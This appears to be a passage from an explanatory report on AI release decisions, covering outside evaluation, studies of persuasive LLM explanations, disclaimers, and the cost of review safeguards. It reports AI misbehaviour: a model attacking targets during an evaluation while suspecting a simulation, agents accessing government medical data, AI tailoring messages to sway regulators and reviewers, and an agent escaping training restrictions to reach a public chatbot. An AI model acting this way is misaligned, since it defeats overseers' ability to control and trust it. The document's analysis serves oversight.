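The institute's results can also be disputed, because the model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which might have made it less careful. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work in this area, replied that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it had also attacked targets it described as real.

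The report came out after GPT-6 Astra's release, but outside evidence protects a release decision only if it reaches the decision-makers before they decide. The value of the September pledges therefore depends on when evaluators get access, whether they can choose their own tests, and whether they can publish without the company's approval. Jackson says OpenAI seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, which is a reason not to rely on a company to pass on bad news.

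Jackson thinks that outside evaluation is not enough and that governments should decide whether a model is safe to release, because companies have strong financial reasons to go ahead. Regulators would have no launch date to meet, but AI systems could still tailor messages to influence them. A regulator would also have few staff, who might rely on AI summaries of the same long reports. If the GoLaxy documents are genuine, at least one company has tried to compile profiles of public officials. Outside evaluators face a milder version of this risk, and they need the shared record and the neutral questions as much as people inside the company do.

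### What training and warnings achieve

In a 2021 experiment by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, people who first filled in a short questionnaire about one of their personality traits became better at spotting advertisements aimed at that trait. Reading a description of the trait was not enough. The questionnaire seems to have worked because it made people think about themselves.

The advertisements were simple and the participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to a safety memo. But the idea is easy to adapt. A finance director who knows that she signs quickly when she fears looking slow is more likely to notice when a memo uses that fear by opening with her competitors' signatures.

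A decision-maker who spots an attempt at influence may still be swayed by it. Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape* accepts that such exercises improve detection, but points out that false information often keeps influencing people after they learn it is false. This fits the finding that warning people about microtargeting doesn't remove its persuasive advantage.

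The way an AI system presents its advice may also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

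The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but further analysis suggested that the increase was about as large when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. The most persuasive style had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI, though it made them slower to decide. Between 30% and 31% of people who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with 22% to 24% of those who read a persuasive explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

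This is a reason for a release panel to ask an assistant for figures and leave the arguments for or against release to people. Participants in the experiment learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could find out within 20 questions how far to trust the AI. A safety reviewer, by contrast, may not learn for months, or ever, that a summary misled her. The explanations in the experiment were also written in good faith, so it doesn't show what effect deceptive ones would have.

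Standing warnings have a better record than expected. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen tended to help people rely on a model when they should and not otherwise. Other measures in the study reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. However, the study concerned an ordinary model's mistakes, not targeted influence, and people may well stop noticing a disclaimer that appears on every document for a year.

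### What the safeguards cost

If eight people each spend two hours reading a full record instead of ten minutes reading a summary, that adds about 15 hours per release. If each also spends half an hour writing down a first view, that adds another four. These are small amounts compared with the several weeks by which OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra. But outside evaluation can take weeks too, and a company that releases a model every month may not have that much time.

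AI help made people more accurate in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, so a panel that banned assistants would probably miss some faults that an assistant would have found. The panel could instead use an assistant after reviewers have recorded their own views, and only to look for errors and missing test conditions. The assistant could still slant the review by missing some problems, but the reviewers could compare its findings with their own.

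Extra checks also make sense only for decisions to relax safety measures, not for decisions to stop an AI system. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A rule that required a full record, six written opinions and a second model before anyone could stop the run would have lengthened that delay.

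One person should be able to stop a system, but several should have to agree before it starts again. Someone could abuse this rule by using an AI system to frighten a cautious employee into needless stops. The company would then lose some days of work, but making up that time is easier than recalling a model that customers are already using.
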